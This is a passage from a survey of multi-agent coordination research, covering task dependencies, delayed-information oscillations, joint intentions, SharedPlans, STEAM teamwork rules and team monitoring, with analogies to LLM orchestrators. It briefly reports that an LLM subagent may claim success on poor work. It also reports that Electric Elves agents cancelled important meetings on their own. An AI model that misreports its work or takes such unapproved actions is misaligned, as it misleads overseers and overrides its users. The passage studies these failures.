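- One task **enables** another if the second cannot succeed without it. The test subagent cannot test the new page until the page exists.
- One task **facilitates** another if it makes the second quicker or better without being necessary. The page subagent can start with made-up field names, but a list of the real ones will save it some rewriting.
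- One task **hinders** another if it makes the second slower or worse. A long test run on a shared machine slows down the database subagent's work.

An agent that can quantify these relations can decide whether to wait. Suppose the page takes 40 minutes without the list of field names and 30 with it. If the list will be ready in 5 minutes, the agent should wait, because it will then finish the page in 35 minutes. If the list will take 15 minutes, the agent should start at once. If the relation were "enables", the agent would have to wait in either case. To make this decision, the agent needs reasonable estimates of how long work will take, including work that another agent is doing.

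A map of all these relations can make the tasks in a job look more interdependent than they are. Lesser and Corkill cite a class of problems in which agents seemed to need to communicate because of how their tasks were related. Mostafa studied these problems and had great difficulty finding a single case where the best strategy required communication. Lesser and Corkill also report that elaborate coordination helps mainly when agents are moderately busy and fairly predictable. When agents have very little or very much work to do, simple methods do quite well.

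### Everyone adjusts at once

Outdated information causes a different problem when agents repeatedly react to one another. In 1979, Brooks and a colleague studied traffic lights that each adjusted their timing to suit the neighbouring lights. By the time one light had adjusted, its neighbours had too, so it had adapted to a pattern that no longer existed. The researchers called this "simultaneous-update uncertainty". Making smaller changes helped, as did making them less often and giving some neighbours' information priority over others'.

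Delaying agents' messages can speed up the whole network. Lesser and Corkill describe experiments by Fernandez and colleagues in which agents jointly solved puzzles with many linked constraints. When the agents added random delays to their outgoing messages, the network could perform better and send fewer messages. Lesser and Corkill hypothesize that the delays give groups of agents time to settle on compatible parts of a solution before an agent changes one of them again. Delays help much less when they affect every agent in the same way.

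### A hundred agents and two queues

Huberman and Hogg published a model of this in 1988. Agents choose between resources, such as two computers, using old information about how many others have chosen each. Kephart and colleagues showed a year later that simulations agreed with the model's equation, as *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) recounts. For two resources, A and B, the equation is

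df/dt = α(ρ − f).

Here f is the share of agents using A, α is the rate at which agents reconsider their choice, and ρ is the share who would choose A based on information about the system from time τ ago. The share using A therefore moves towards the share who prefer it based on that outdated information.

In a simple example, 100 identical agents are split between two equally fast queues. Each minute, 20 agents picked at random look at a board showing the length of both queues, and all 20 choose the shorter one. Queue A starts with 60 agents and B with 40. On average, 12 of the first 20 are in A and move to B, which leaves A with 48. If the board is up to date, the next 20 all choose A, which brings it to about 58. Because the agents move in batches, A never settles at 50, but it soon stays between about 44 and 56.

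Now suppose the board's information is three minutes old, and the board has been showing 60 agents in A and 40 in the other queue for a while. The agents keep leaving A long after it has become the shorter queue. By the time the board shows that A has dropped below 50, A is down to 25. Then the agents all head back to A and overshoot again. The top row of the table gives the average number in A.

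| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 60 | 48 | 38 | 31 | 25 | 40 | 52 | 61 | 69 | 75 | 60 |
| Diverse agents | 60 | 57 | 55 | 53 | 51 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

The number of identical agents in each queue keeps swinging between 25 and 75 every ten minutes. At the extremes, the average agent is in a queue of 62.5 instead of 50. Each agent chooses sensibly given the information it has, and following the rule more carefully would not help any of them.

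Two plain queues produce only this regular swing. Chaos requires a more complicated payoff, such as that of a computer that becomes more useful as a few agents share results on it, and less useful once it is crowded. A small change in the number of agents using it can then attract others or drive them away, depending on how full it is. With a long enough delay, the swings become chaotic, meaning that they never settle into a repeating pattern and a tiny difference at the start soon leads to a completely different course. *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* describes such oscillations and chaos as driving a system far from its best performance.

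### Why differences between agents help

The bottom row of the table uses the same outdated board but different agents. Of the 100, 25 always prefer A and 25 always prefer B, perhaps because that queue is closer. The other 50 vary in how much longer one queue must be before they choose the other, with their switching points spread evenly from B being 100 longer to A being 100 longer. When the board shows 60 in A and 40 in B, 45 agents prefer A and 55 prefer B, whereas all 100 identical agents would prefer B.

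This weaker reaction stops the swings. An imbalance of 10 on the board now changes the number who prefer A by only 5. Each minute's imbalance is therefore at most 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 times the largest earlier imbalance that still affects the agents' choices. The imbalance shrinks toward zero however old the board is, but it shrinks more slowly when the board is older.

A designer does not have to choose the mixture in advance. *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (Hogg and Huberman, 1991) used rewards to increase the number of agents following effective strategies at the expense of the rest. This turned an almost uniform population into a diverse one and replaced the chaos with a stable state. The queues show why rewarding success can favour unusual agents. An agent whose information is eight minutes old, instead of three, is half a swing out of step with the others. It always joins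 the queue they are leaving, and over the next five minutes, the average time between its choices, it is usually in the shorter one. If too many agents copied it, they would form a new crowd and the advantage would disappear.

*Stabilizing distributed queuing systems using feedback based on diversity* (Billard, 1997) applied the model to resources with real queues, using agents that learned from rewards, and also controlled the instability. It drew on earlier results in which agents differed in how far back they looked.

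Randomness can stabilise a group of agents, as diversity can. *Beliefs and Cooperation*, a study of agents deciding whether to contribute to a group effort, found that long delays made one kind of agent unstable when there was little uncertainty. More uncertainty stabilised the group, whatever the delay, and so did more diversity. In the queue example, 100 copies of one program could therefore avoid the swings if each chose at random, with only a mild preference for the shorter queue. Their choices would have to be independent, because copies that all drew the same random number would still move together.

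Another option is selective misinformation, which Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005) proposed in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations* to deal with swings in resource use caused by delayed status reports. It works only on agents that act on the reports they receive, and misleading them gives them a good reason to ignore those reports.

All these remedies are for systems with no central controller. A single orchestrator could send 50 agents to each queue. It would lose that advantage if several orchestrators, each with its own subagents, shared the same two computers and chose between them using the same outdated board. Running the orchestrators on copies of one model would make the outcome in the top row of the table more likely, unless differences in their instructions, information or random choices led them to pick different computers.

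## 1990 to 1996: what it means for a team to be committed

Agents using partial global planning reported a change of plan only when it was large enough to matter, a threshold their designers chose for efficiency. From 1990, several researchers asked what an agent owes its teammates after agreeing to act with them, particularly when it discovers that the work is finished or pointless. They began with what it means for a single agent to intend something.

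### A goal that persists

An agent that drops a goal at the first difficulty was never committed to it, but an agent that can never drop a goal will go on pursuing the impossible. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, therefore described intention through the conditions under which an agent may drop its goals. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, wrote these conditions as a formula. Agent x has p as a persistent goal, for a reason q, if

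(BEL x ¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p) ∧ (UNTIL [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)] (GOAL x ◇p)).

BEL stands for what x believes and GOAL for what it wants. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". ◇p means p will be true at some point, and □¬p means it never will be. So x believes p is false now and wants it to become true. x keeps wanting this until x believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q, its reason for wanting p, no longer holds.

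In the online shop, the database subagent might have the goal of adding a "closed" mark to customer records, because the shop must keep old invoices. It may stop when the mark exists, when it finds the database cannot store one, or when it learns that the shop no longer needs the invoices, but not just because its first attempt failed.

A single agent can always apply this rule, because the theory assumes that agents know their own beliefs. In a team, one member may know that the goal is impossible while the others are still working toward it.

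### Traffic and convoys

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) compares drivers in ordinary traffic with drivers who decide to travel as a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic act at the same time, and signs and rules coordinate them, but nobody would call them a team. A convoy seems to act more like a single agent with its own beliefs and goals.

Levesque and colleagues explained what a convoy needs by describing one that fails. Driver A is to lead driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A then realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he drops his goal as impossible, and nothing in the agreement stops him from speeding away. Or B may recognise the way home and pull over to enjoy the scenery without telling A.

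The convoy can fail even if neither of these things happens. When A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that A can no longer lead him, and make other plans. If B has car trouble and stops, A may assume that B now knows the way and drive on. If B realises that A might think this, he may be reluctant to stop at all. Each driver needs to be able to count on the other to signal before leaving, so that he can assume the convoy is still on if there is no signal.

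### The joint persistent goal

Levesque and colleagues tried to define a team's commitment by treating the team as one agent and replacing belief with mutual belief in the formula above. Agents mutually believe something if they all believe it, all believe that they all believe it, and so on without end. Levesque and colleagues credited Henry Kautz with noticing that this definition fits only teams whose members never discover the goal's outcome on their own. Suppose x alone discovers that p is impossible. A rational agent must then drop p, but the formula requires both agents to keep wanting p until they mutually believe that it is impossible, which they do not yet.

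Their solution was to require less of each member. Agent x has p as a weak goal, relative to its teammate y, in any of these cases:

- x does not believe that p is true, and wants it to become true.
- x believes that p is true, and wants the two of them to mutually believe this.
- x believes that p will never be true, and wants the two of them to mutually believe this.

The two agents have a joint persistent goal if

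(MB x y ¬p) ∧ (MG x y p) ∧ (UNTIL [(MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p) ∨ (MB x y ¬q)] (WMG x y p)).

MB stands for mutual belief, MG for mutual belief that both agents want p, and WMG for mutual belief that both have p as a weak goal. In words:

1. They mutually believe that p is false now.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that the reason q no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal.

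The definition implies a duty to inform, although it does not mention messages. Suppose x privately learns that p is impossible. It must drop p as an ordinary goal, so the two agents no longer share the full commitment. However, under the third condition, which bound both agents from the start, x must keep p as a weak goal until they reach mutual belief about p. The first case of a weak goal no longer applies because x has stopped wanting p, and the second does not apply because x does not believe that p is true. That leaves the last case, in which x wants both agents to know that p is impossible. It must keep wanting this until they do, and the usual way to achieve it is to tell y.

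The same reasoning applies when x learns that p is already true. Cohen and Levesque's 1991 version adds the case where the goal has become irrelevant because the reason for it no longer holds.

Meanwhile, y has to keep working, even if it suspects that x has given up. Levesque and colleagues defended this as rational because, at worst, y wastes some effort before x tells it to stop, whereas a team whose members all quit at the first doubt would break up.

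This defence works only if x is really committed. By their definition, if one party is suspicious of the other's goals, there is no joint commitment, even if the other party thinks there is. They acknowledged that the theory offers no way to recognise a true commitment or avoid deception. Later work on social commitments replaced these private states of mind with publicly recorded promises.

### Separating the promise from the rules for leaving it

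In *Commitments and conventions* (1993), Jennings argued that every method of coordination can be reduced to commitments and conventions. A commitment is a pledge to do something, and a convention is a rule that specifies when an agent should reconsider a commitment and what it should then do, including whom to tell. Commitments make agents predictable enough for others to plan around them, and conventions let agents adapt when circumstances change.

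Jennings objected that Cohen and Levesque had built one particular convention into their definition of commitment. If the convention is separate from the commitment, a designer can adjust it to suit the system. Jennings gave an example for agents that can send few messages. An agent that achieves its goal tells every agent whose work is related to it. If it abandons the goal, it must tell the agents that cannot succeed without its result. It also tells agents that would merely have found the result useful, unless the channel is overloaded. In the shop, a page subagent that gives up must tell the test subagent, which has nothing to test without the page.

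Members of a team have less freedom than agents working alone. At a minimum, Jennings required each member to tell all the others if it changed its commitment to the shared goal or to pursuing it with this team. The others would then check whether the joint work could still succeed.

Agents can do worse when they reconsider their plans too often. Jennings cited 1991 experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered their plans did best, followed by moderately cautious agents and then very cautious ones. A more elaborate convention was more useful in settings that changed quickly.

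To support his thesis, Jennings redescribed several existing methods in terms of commitments and conventions. In partial global planning, for example, the plan summaries are commitments and the threshold for reporting a change is a convention. But he also allowed a convention to be empty, with no grounds for reconsidering a commitment and no action to take. With a definition that broad, it is hard to imagine a method that would count against the thesis. The thesis is more useful as a checklist for designers, who can ask what each agent has promised, when it may stop and whom it must tell.

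### Joint responsibility in a power network

Jennings's interest in these rules came partly from repeated coordination failures in a system for managing electricity transport, built with the multi-agent toolkit GRATE. *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (Jennings, 1992) reports that when something unexpected happened, agents continued with a goal that one of them already knew was obsolete. Some stopped working on a request when a more important task arrived, without telling the agent that had made the request. Others waited for the results of abandoned tasks.

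An improved version, GRATE*, used a model that Jennings called joint responsibility. Its agents commit to an agreed plan as well as a shared goal. The distinction matters because an agent that finds a fault in the plan usually needs a new plan, whereas an agent that finds the goal impossible should stop.

The main example has three agents. The monitoring agent reads messages from the power network and decides whether they indicate a fault. The blackout agent works out which part of the network is out of service. The diagnosis agent makes a quick estimate of which equipment has failed, then a more careful one that it checks against the blackout area. *Using joint responsibility to co-ordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments* (Jennings and Mamdani, 1999, a reprint of a 1992 paper) lists the grounds on which these agents may leave their joint work.

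| Ground | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is already achieved | Another agent has found the faulty equipment | Stop |
| The reason for the goal is gone | The alarms do not correspond to a fault | Stop |
| The goal is impossible | Too few alarm messages arrive for a diagnosis | Stop |
| The plan will not achieve the goal | The network has changed so much that the agents' models of it are wrong | Make a new plan |
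| A step is impossible | The monitoring agent no longer receives data | Make a new plan, perhaps with other agents |
| A step went wrong | An unplanned task delays the blackout agent | Reschedule |

In all six cases, the agent suspends its part of the work and tells its teammates the reason and any remedy it has.

The agent that notices the need for joint work becomes the leader. It asks the others whether they will take part, chooses a plan, and proposes a time for each step. If an agent has a more important commitment at that time, it proposes a later time, and the leader reschedules the remaining steps. This process is more centralized than the contract net and closer to an LLM orchestrator, but each agent checks the leader's proposal against its own commitments before accepting.

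Jennings and Mamdani compared three ways of organising the agents:

- The responsible group followed the full model.
- The selfish group formed teams and plans in the same way, but an agent that found the joint work doomed simply stopped and did not tell the others.
- The implicit group had no joint goal or formal team. Its agents sent one another information that they knew the others were interested in.

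The researchers varied the chance that the joint work would become unsustainable. The reasons were spread evenly over the grounds in the table, and the problem could arise at any time. They measured wasted effort as the number of processing cycles between when the problem arose and when each agent stopped its part, averaged over the three agents and 100 runs.

The responsible group wasted significantly less effort than the other two, and the selfish group wasted the most. In the selfish group, agents that could not detect the problem on their own kept working until they had finished all their steps. The implicit group did better because ordinary exchange of information sometimes revealed that a task had become pointless.

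The responsible and selfish groups formed teams and plans in the same way, so the reduction in wasted work comes from what agents did when they left, mainly telling the others. But the measure favours agents that give notice, because it counts only how long agents go on with doomed work and leaves out the effort of forming a team and sending the messages.

Jennings and Mamdani looked at those costs separately. The responsible group always started later than the implicit group, because it built a new team and plan each time. Slower message delivery also delayed its start and finish more than the implicit group's. They concluded that simpler or more urgent jobs might need a more efficient protocol. In most cases, though, the responsible group needed no more processing power than the implicit one.

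### SharedPlans: helping teammates with their parts

Joint persistent goals require an agent to report whether the goal has been achieved, but not to share anything else its teammates might need to know. In the shop, the database and page subagents could both fulfil this duty by reporting that their parts were finished, and customers could still log in to closed accounts.

The SharedPlans theory, which Grosz and Sidner introduced in 1990 and Grosz and Kraus revised in 1996, covers more of what teammates do for one another than joint intentions does. Tambe compared the two theories in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* while building STEAM, a system that drew on both. In a full SharedPlan, the members mutually believe that they all intend the group to do the job, and they agree on a recipe, the steps that make up the job. For each step, some member or subgroup has a full plan. The others don't have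 to know that plan's details, but they must believe that the step can be done and intend that their teammates succeed.

The theory calls this attitude "intending that". It concerns what another agent or the whole group will do, whereas an ordinary intention concerns the agent's own actions. "Intending that" gives an agent a reason to help and share information. For example, if the database subagent intends that the page subagent succeed, and believes knowing about the "closed" mark would help, it has a reason to mention the mark before anyone asks.

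Tambe described simulated scout helicopters that inspect a battle position while the rest of their company waits. Under joint intentions, the scouts have to report that they have finished, even if they haven't considered what the company will do next. The company also needs the enemy's coordinates to choose good attacking positions. SharedPlans can account for the scouts sending these, but only if the scouts reason about how their findings affect the next step.

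The extra reasoning also requires knowledge that an agent may lack, such as how the page subagent's login code works. An agreed recipe that includes how login depends on the record would supply that knowledge, but a willingness to help does not.

A full SharedPlan is an ideal that a team may never reach. Teams normally have a partial one, in which some steps are undecided or unassigned. The members then intend that somebody will do an unassigned step, which may lead one of them to volunteer or to persuade another. This shared intention is a remedy for one kind of misallocation, in which no agent takes on a task.

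### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

Joint persistent goals and SharedPlans both rely on mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that agents could always reach it. But as Jennings pointed out, Halpern and Moses had shown in 1984 that agents cannot reach mutual belief by exchanging messages if delivery is not guaranteed or takes an uncertain amount of time.

The standard illustration is the coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose by attacking alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends the message "attack at dawn". Even if it arrives, A doesn't know that it has, so B sends a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm that too, and so on.

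No cleverer plan can solve this. Suppose there is a plan under which the generals never attack alone, never attack if no messages arrive, but do sometimes attack. Among all the exchanges that lead to an attack, take one in which the fewest messages arrive, and suppose that A sent the last of these. If the enemy instead captures this messenger and any later ones, A has still received exactly the same messages, so A attacks. B must then attack too, because the plan never lets a general attack alone. They have then attacked with one message fewer than the minimum, which is a contradiction.

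A team member who privately learns that the goal is impossible may therefore never be fully released from the duty to inform the others. It can send the news and receive a confirmation, but the two agents still do not have mutual belief if messages can get lost. The same problem affects the start of a joint commitment, because its first two conditions also require mutual belief.

Jennings settled for approximate agreement. One member always learns the news first, so a team cannot have identical beliefs at every moment. That member should tell the teammates it affects as early as possible, and the team should accept that its members will disagree for a while. The harm this does depends on the job, from some wasted processing cycles when an agent in the power network hears the news late to the loss of an army when a general attacks alone.

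Tambe's *Teamwork in Real-world, Dynamic Environments* weakened the duty to report. Its simulated helicopter pilots could endanger the mission by breaking radio silence, so they had to report only when the benefit to the team outweighed the risk. Their teammates had to infer what they could from observation. For example, if the whole company reaches a well-marked waypoint, nobody needs to announce it.

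More recent work questions whether teams need full mutual belief. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) describes a General Y who finds an enemy camp but is too weak to attack it alone. She knows that General Z will arrive at noon the next day, after she has had to move on. She sets traps to delay the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning, Y receives a false report that Z has been captured. Z arrives at noon, hears about the traps and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy from escaping.

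The generals defeated the enemy together, yet there was never a moment when both believed in the plan. Before noon Z did not know the enemy was there, and by noon Y had given up hope. Each only needed the right beliefs, including beliefs about the other's beliefs, when acting. Friedenberg and Halpern call this action-stamped common belief and argue that it is, in a sense, necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour. Only actions that must happen simultaneously require ordinary common belief, which everyone holds at the same time.

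This makes many handoffs between agents easier than the older theories suggest. The database subagent can add the "closed" mark, leave a note and finish, and the page subagent can read the note when it starts work. Neither needs to know what the other believes afterwards. If both changes must take effect at the same instant, the orchestrator can avoid the generals' problem by releasing them in one operation. The handoff still depends on the note reaching the page subagent, just as General Y's plan depended on the soldier reaching General Z.

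## 1995 to 2002: what broke when agent teams were run

The simulated helicopter pilots that Tambe later equipped with STEAM at first had no theory of teamwork. In the mid-1990s, his group at the University of Southern California (USC) wrote programs that flew attack helicopters in a military training simulator, in battles that could include hundreds of other simulated vehicles. Each pilot was a separate program, and experienced human pilots specified the missions.

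In a typical mission, a company of up to eight helicopters received orders at its home base and flew to a holding point. One or two scouts went ahead to inspect the battle position while the rest waited. When the scouts reported, the others moved up, attacked and flew home. The programmers wrote separate rules for each exchange of information, such as one that made a scout report once it had finished. The rules worked with two or three pilots and few enemy vehicles, but they failed repeatedly with larger teams and more complicated missions in demonstrations and exercises during 1995 and 1996.

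### Nine failures

Tambe published nine of these failures. In four of them, pilots waited forever:

- A lone scout crashed into a hillside on its way to the battle position, and the company kept waiting for its report.
- In another run only the scout reached the holding point, because the other helicopters had crashed or the enemy had shot them down. It inspected the battle position anyway, then waited for a company that no longer existed.
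- The orders failed to make any pilot the scout. The company flew to the holding point and waited for a report that no pilot was going to send.
- Two companies used the same radio channels by accident. Interference wiped out a commander's first message, and its company hung indefinitely.

All four cases look the same from outside because the helicopters sit still, but the causes are dead agents, a misallocated task and a lost message. The company with the crashed scout was not strictly deadlocked, because the scout was not waiting for anything, so a program that looked only for agents waiting for one another would have missed it.

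Two failures came from a bad start. In one run, a pilot processed its orders before the others and flew off towards the battle position alone. In another, the commander sent instructions while some pilots were busy with other tasks. Those pilots did not register the instructions, so they could not choose the right actions.

In two more cases, a pilot did not tell its company something important. In one, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving its company at the battle position. In the other, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle that the company was trying to avoid, and the company, unaware of this, planned a detour around it. Both resemble the convoy driver who pulls over without signalling. In the last case every helicopter had run out of ammunition, yet the company did not conclude that its mission was over.

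Tambe's group first responded by adding rules for each failure. But no one knew which rule to write until a failure happened in a run, and new failures kept appearing as the teams grew. The rules were also specific to helicopters, so they would be little help in a different job.

A deeper problem was that the programs recorded fighting the enemy, which the company does together, as the pilot's own activity, just like hiding behind a hill between shots, which each pilot does alone. A commander could therefore stop fighting in the same way that it stopped hiding, with nothing in its plan to indicate that other pilots were affected.

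### How STEAM runs a joint activity

STEAM replaced the special rules with 283 general rules about teamwork, and each pilot had a copy. A team following these rules carries out a joint activity in four steps.

When an activity begins, the agent works out whether the activity belongs to the whole team, a subteam or one agent. Along with its private information, each agent keeps a record of what it thinks the team mutually believes. Only a team activity can change this record.

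**Agreeing to start.** The team leader broadcasts a request, the others confirm in turn, and the activity begins once everyone has confirmed. If the confirmations do not arrive within a time limit, the leader repeats the request. The duty from joint persistent goals to tell teammates that a goal has become pointless applies even while the team is still agreeing. This procedure stops a pilot from setting off alone and lets the leader find out when its orders have not registered.

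**Agreeing to stop.** An agent may end a team activity only by updating the team's shared beliefs, usually by sending a message. For example, a pilot that sees an enemy tank on the way home broadcasts that the company should abandon the flight plan and evade, rather than swerving alone. It includes the tank's position and direction because the designers have specified that evading requires this information. The rule about shared beliefs also prevents a commander from leaving silently and a pilot from destroying a target without telling anyone.

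To monitor roles, the designers use three relations to describe how an activity depends on its members' roles. Some activities need every role, as when one group scouts and the other waits. Others need at least one member who can still perform its role, as in combat, which becomes impossible only when every helicopter has run out of ammunition. One role may also depend on another, as when pilots flying in formation depend on the lead helicopter.

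If a missing role makes the activity impossible, the team tries to repair it by jointly looking for a member or subteam that has the right abilities and can be spared from its present role. The substitute announces the change and drops its old duties. This solves the case in which the orders named no scout. In the two cases where the company lost most of its members or its only scout, Tambe found that no repair was possible, but the survivors at least concluded that the mission had failed and went home.

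The orchestrator in the online shop could use the same description of roles. However, a failed role would be harder to detect there than a helicopter wreck, because a subagent may report success on work it did badly.

### When a message is worth sending

Agreeing at the start and end of every joint activity takes many messages. STEAM's agents decided whether to send each one by comparing the penalty for sending it with the expected penalty for not sending it.

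Suppose an agent has learned that a team activity is over. Let B be the benefit to the team of ending it, C<sub>c</sub> the cost of a message, τ the probability that its teammates do not already know, and C<sub>mt</sub> the cost of the miscoordination that follows if they don't. Sending the message is worth B − C<sub>c</sub>, and staying silent is worth B − τC<sub>mt</sub> on average. The agent should send it if

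τC<sub>mt</sub> > C<sub>c</sub>.

For example, suppose sending a message carries a penalty of 2 and there is a 10% chance that teammates have missed what the agent has seen. If the agent sees that the company has passed a waypoint, and confusion about this would carry a penalty of 10, the expected penalty for silence is 1, so the agent sends nothing. If it sees an enemy tank and confusion would carry a penalty of 100, the expected penalty for silence rises to 10, so it sends the message. The helicopter pilots behaved this way when visibility was good.

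Sometimes an agent isn't sure that an event really ends the activity. If δ is the probability that it does, and C<sub>n</sub> is the nuisance of a false alarm, the condition becomes

δτC<sub>mt</sub> > C<sub>c</sub> + (1 − δ)C<sub>n</sub>.

When δ is small, the agent can send a weaker message that the activity is under threat. This helps less than correctly announcing that the activity is over, but it does not make the team stop unnecessarily.

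In practice, the calculation was cruder than the formulas. STEAM used only low, medium and high values, and its designers supplied the costs. To estimate τ, each agent assumed that teammates in the same place could see whatever it saw.

### Results in three domains

Tambe tried STEAM on the attack company, on transport helicopters that landed troops under escort, and on simulated football players for the RoboCup tournament.

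| | Largest team | Total rules per agent | STEAM rules used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack helicopters | 8 | 1,575 | 283 |
| Transport helicopters | 16 | 1,333 | 283 |
| Football players | 11 | 454 | 110 |

The transport team reused all of STEAM's rules, and the programmers wrote no new coordination rules. The football players used only 38% of STEAM's rules. They could not reliably recognise what was happening on the field, including their own teammates' failed passes, so the rules for monitoring and repairing roles were of little use.

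The helicopter teams took part in about ten military exercises, and the human pilots who assessed them reported favourably. To test the message formula, Tambe compared three versions of each helicopter team. The balanced version used the formula, the cautious one always communicated, and the reckless one sent a message only when miscoordination could do serious harm.

The cautious teams sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the balanced ones for the same mission. On a single workstation, they could not keep up with the simulation once they had more than six attack pilots or seven transport pilots. The reckless attack company got stuck on the way to the battle position even in normal conditions. The reckless transport team completed its standard mission with only one or two messages but went wrong when Tambe made the transports arrive late at the meeting point. The balanced teams coped in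 both domains, and the balanced attack company sent more messages when visibility was poor.

Tambe reports that STEAM handles all nine of the original failures. Those failures guided its design, so the transport team is better evidence that the rules are general. He left some problems open. The leader's choice settled any disagreement about what to do next, and repeating a lost message does not solve the two generals' problem.

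### Comparing plans with teammates

Pilot agents that used STEAM still failed when it wrongly assumed that teammates would all see the same things. *The Role of Agent-Modeling in Agent Robustness* (Kaminka, Tambe and Hopper, 1998) describes three helicopters that flew to a landmark, where two attackers were to land while a scout went ahead. One attacker's sensor failed to detect the landmark, so it flew on towards the enemy with the scout while the other attacker landed. Neither teammate complained, and the faulty attacker drew no conclusion from seeing that the other had landed.

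In another run, one of three pilots did not receive the correct mission. It hovered at the starting point indefinitely while the others flew off on a mission they could not carry out without it, and again no agent reacted.

Human observers usually spotted such failures quickly, even without knowing the cause, because the helicopters were obviously not acting together. Kaminka and Tambe (2011), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, first published in 2000, gave the agents a similar ability. The pilots could not stay in constant radio contact because they were in hostile territory, the messages would have used too many resources, and in some cases the radio itself had failed.

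In socially attentive monitoring, an agent infers from a teammate's visible behaviour which plan the teammate is following, then compares it with its own plan from the top down. The faulty attacker and its teammate are both carrying out the mission, so they agree at the highest level. One level down, the attacker is following the flight plan while its teammate is waiting at the landmark. Both are team plans, on which all members should agree, so the difference means something has gone wrong. Further down, the pilots' plans may differ without indicating a fault, since a scout and an attacker have different jobs.

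The agent can then work out the reason. A pilot stops following the flight plan if it sees the enemy, receives an order to halt or detects the landmark, and it starts waiting only if it has detected the landmark. The teammate must therefore believe that it has reached the landmark, so the faulty attacker adopts this belief and lands.

Adopting a teammate's belief is safe only if the teammate is right. Kaminka and colleagues assumed that sensors might miss a landmark but would not detect one that wasn't there. Without that assumption, this kind of recovery could spread an error, as the vehicle-tracking stations did when one reported a vehicle that did not exist.

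### How many failures an observer catches

Behaviour is often ambiguous. A landed attacker may be waiting at the landmark or obeying an order to halt. A scout flying forward may have detected the landmark and begun scouting, or it may not have detected it and still be flying in formation. In the basic method, an agent chooses the interpretation in which the team agrees most.

Kaminka and Tambe tested this on the landmark mission. Each of the three pilots could detect or miss the landmark, which gives eight cases. In six of them, the pilots followed different plans.

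| Observer and method | Disagreements caught, out of 6 | False alarms, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, assuming the most agreement | 4 | 0 |
| One attacker, assuming the least agreement | 6 | 2 |
| The scout, assuming the most agreement | 6 | 0 |

The attacker missed the cases in which both attackers followed one plan and the scout followed the other. The scout looked the same to the attacker under either plan, so the attacker assumed that the scout agreed. Assuming disagreement instead caught every failure but also raised false alarms. Kaminka and Tambe proved that no fixed rule based only on the amount of agreement can avoid both errors, because the same behaviour can come from a team that agrees and from one that doesn't. But an agent can try both assumptions and send a message to check only when they give different answers. A message would have been necessary in four of the eight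 cases.

The scout did better because attackers fly under one plan and land under the other. This led to a simple solution, having teammates watch one another. If, for every pair of team plans, at least one member would behave visibly differently under the two, then at least one agent will notice each disagreement, and there will be no false alarms. Each agent can use the basic method and needs to watch only the members whose behaviour reveals the plan. The proof also requires that the observer's list of possible plans always includes the one its teammate is following.

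These conditions are difficult to meet in the online shop. The orchestrator normally receives only a subagent's final report, and an LLM subagent can make up a plan that is not on any list. Giving a second agent access to the edits and commands would let it see the subagent's work, but it would still have to judge whether an unfamiliar sequence of edits served the agreed plan.

Comparing plans also cannot detect a failure that the whole team shares. Kaminka and Tambe considered a mission in which the scout never finds the enemy. The scout keeps searching and the two attackers keep waiting. All three agree on what they are doing, so the monitor detects no failure. Researchers who designed exception-handling services tried to handle such stalls from outside the team.

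The earlier experiments by Kaminka and colleagues measured recovery as well as detection. The researchers ran each of the eight landmark cases twice, first with the monitoring agent as an attacker and then as the scout. At least one pilot missed the landmark in 14 of the 16 runs, and the monitoring agent resolved 11 of these. In two of the 14, all three pilots missed the landmark, so there was no difference between them for the monitoring agent to detect.

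Diagnosing failures was less reliable than detecting them. In one mission, neither attacker received the scout's call to join it. The scout correctly detected a disagreement but wrongly guessed that headquarters had ordered the attackers to halt, so a repair based on that guess could have failed.

### Electric Elves

In June 2000, researchers at USC's Information Sciences Institute began using a team of agents called Electric Elves in their own office. The system gave each of about a dozen people an agent named Friday, which could reschedule its user's meetings, order meals, track the user's location and volunteer the user for research presentations. The Fridays coordinated through STEAM. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* describes how, when Tambe was stuck in traffic after going to the airport, the system detected from his satellite position that he would miss a meeting.

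The agents held an auction to find a presenter. Each Friday agent could bid for its user, stating whether the user was able and willing to present. In Smith's contract net, a node that won a task did the work itself, but here the winning agent committed its user to do it.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) explains how the first version of Friday decided when to consult its user. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen details of the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned two decision trees, which are sets of branching questions that sort cases into types. One tree chose an action, and the other determined whether Friday could take it without asking.

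When Friday had learned to ask, it waited for an answer indefinitely. Colleagues arrived for a meeting and sat there with no word from the absent user's agent, much as the helicopter company had waited for its scout. The researchers therefore added a time limit. If the user did not answer within five minutes, Friday decided alone. Performance improved, but once the system was running around the clock, it produced what Scerri and colleagues called dramatic failures:

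- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after the time limit forced it to choose.
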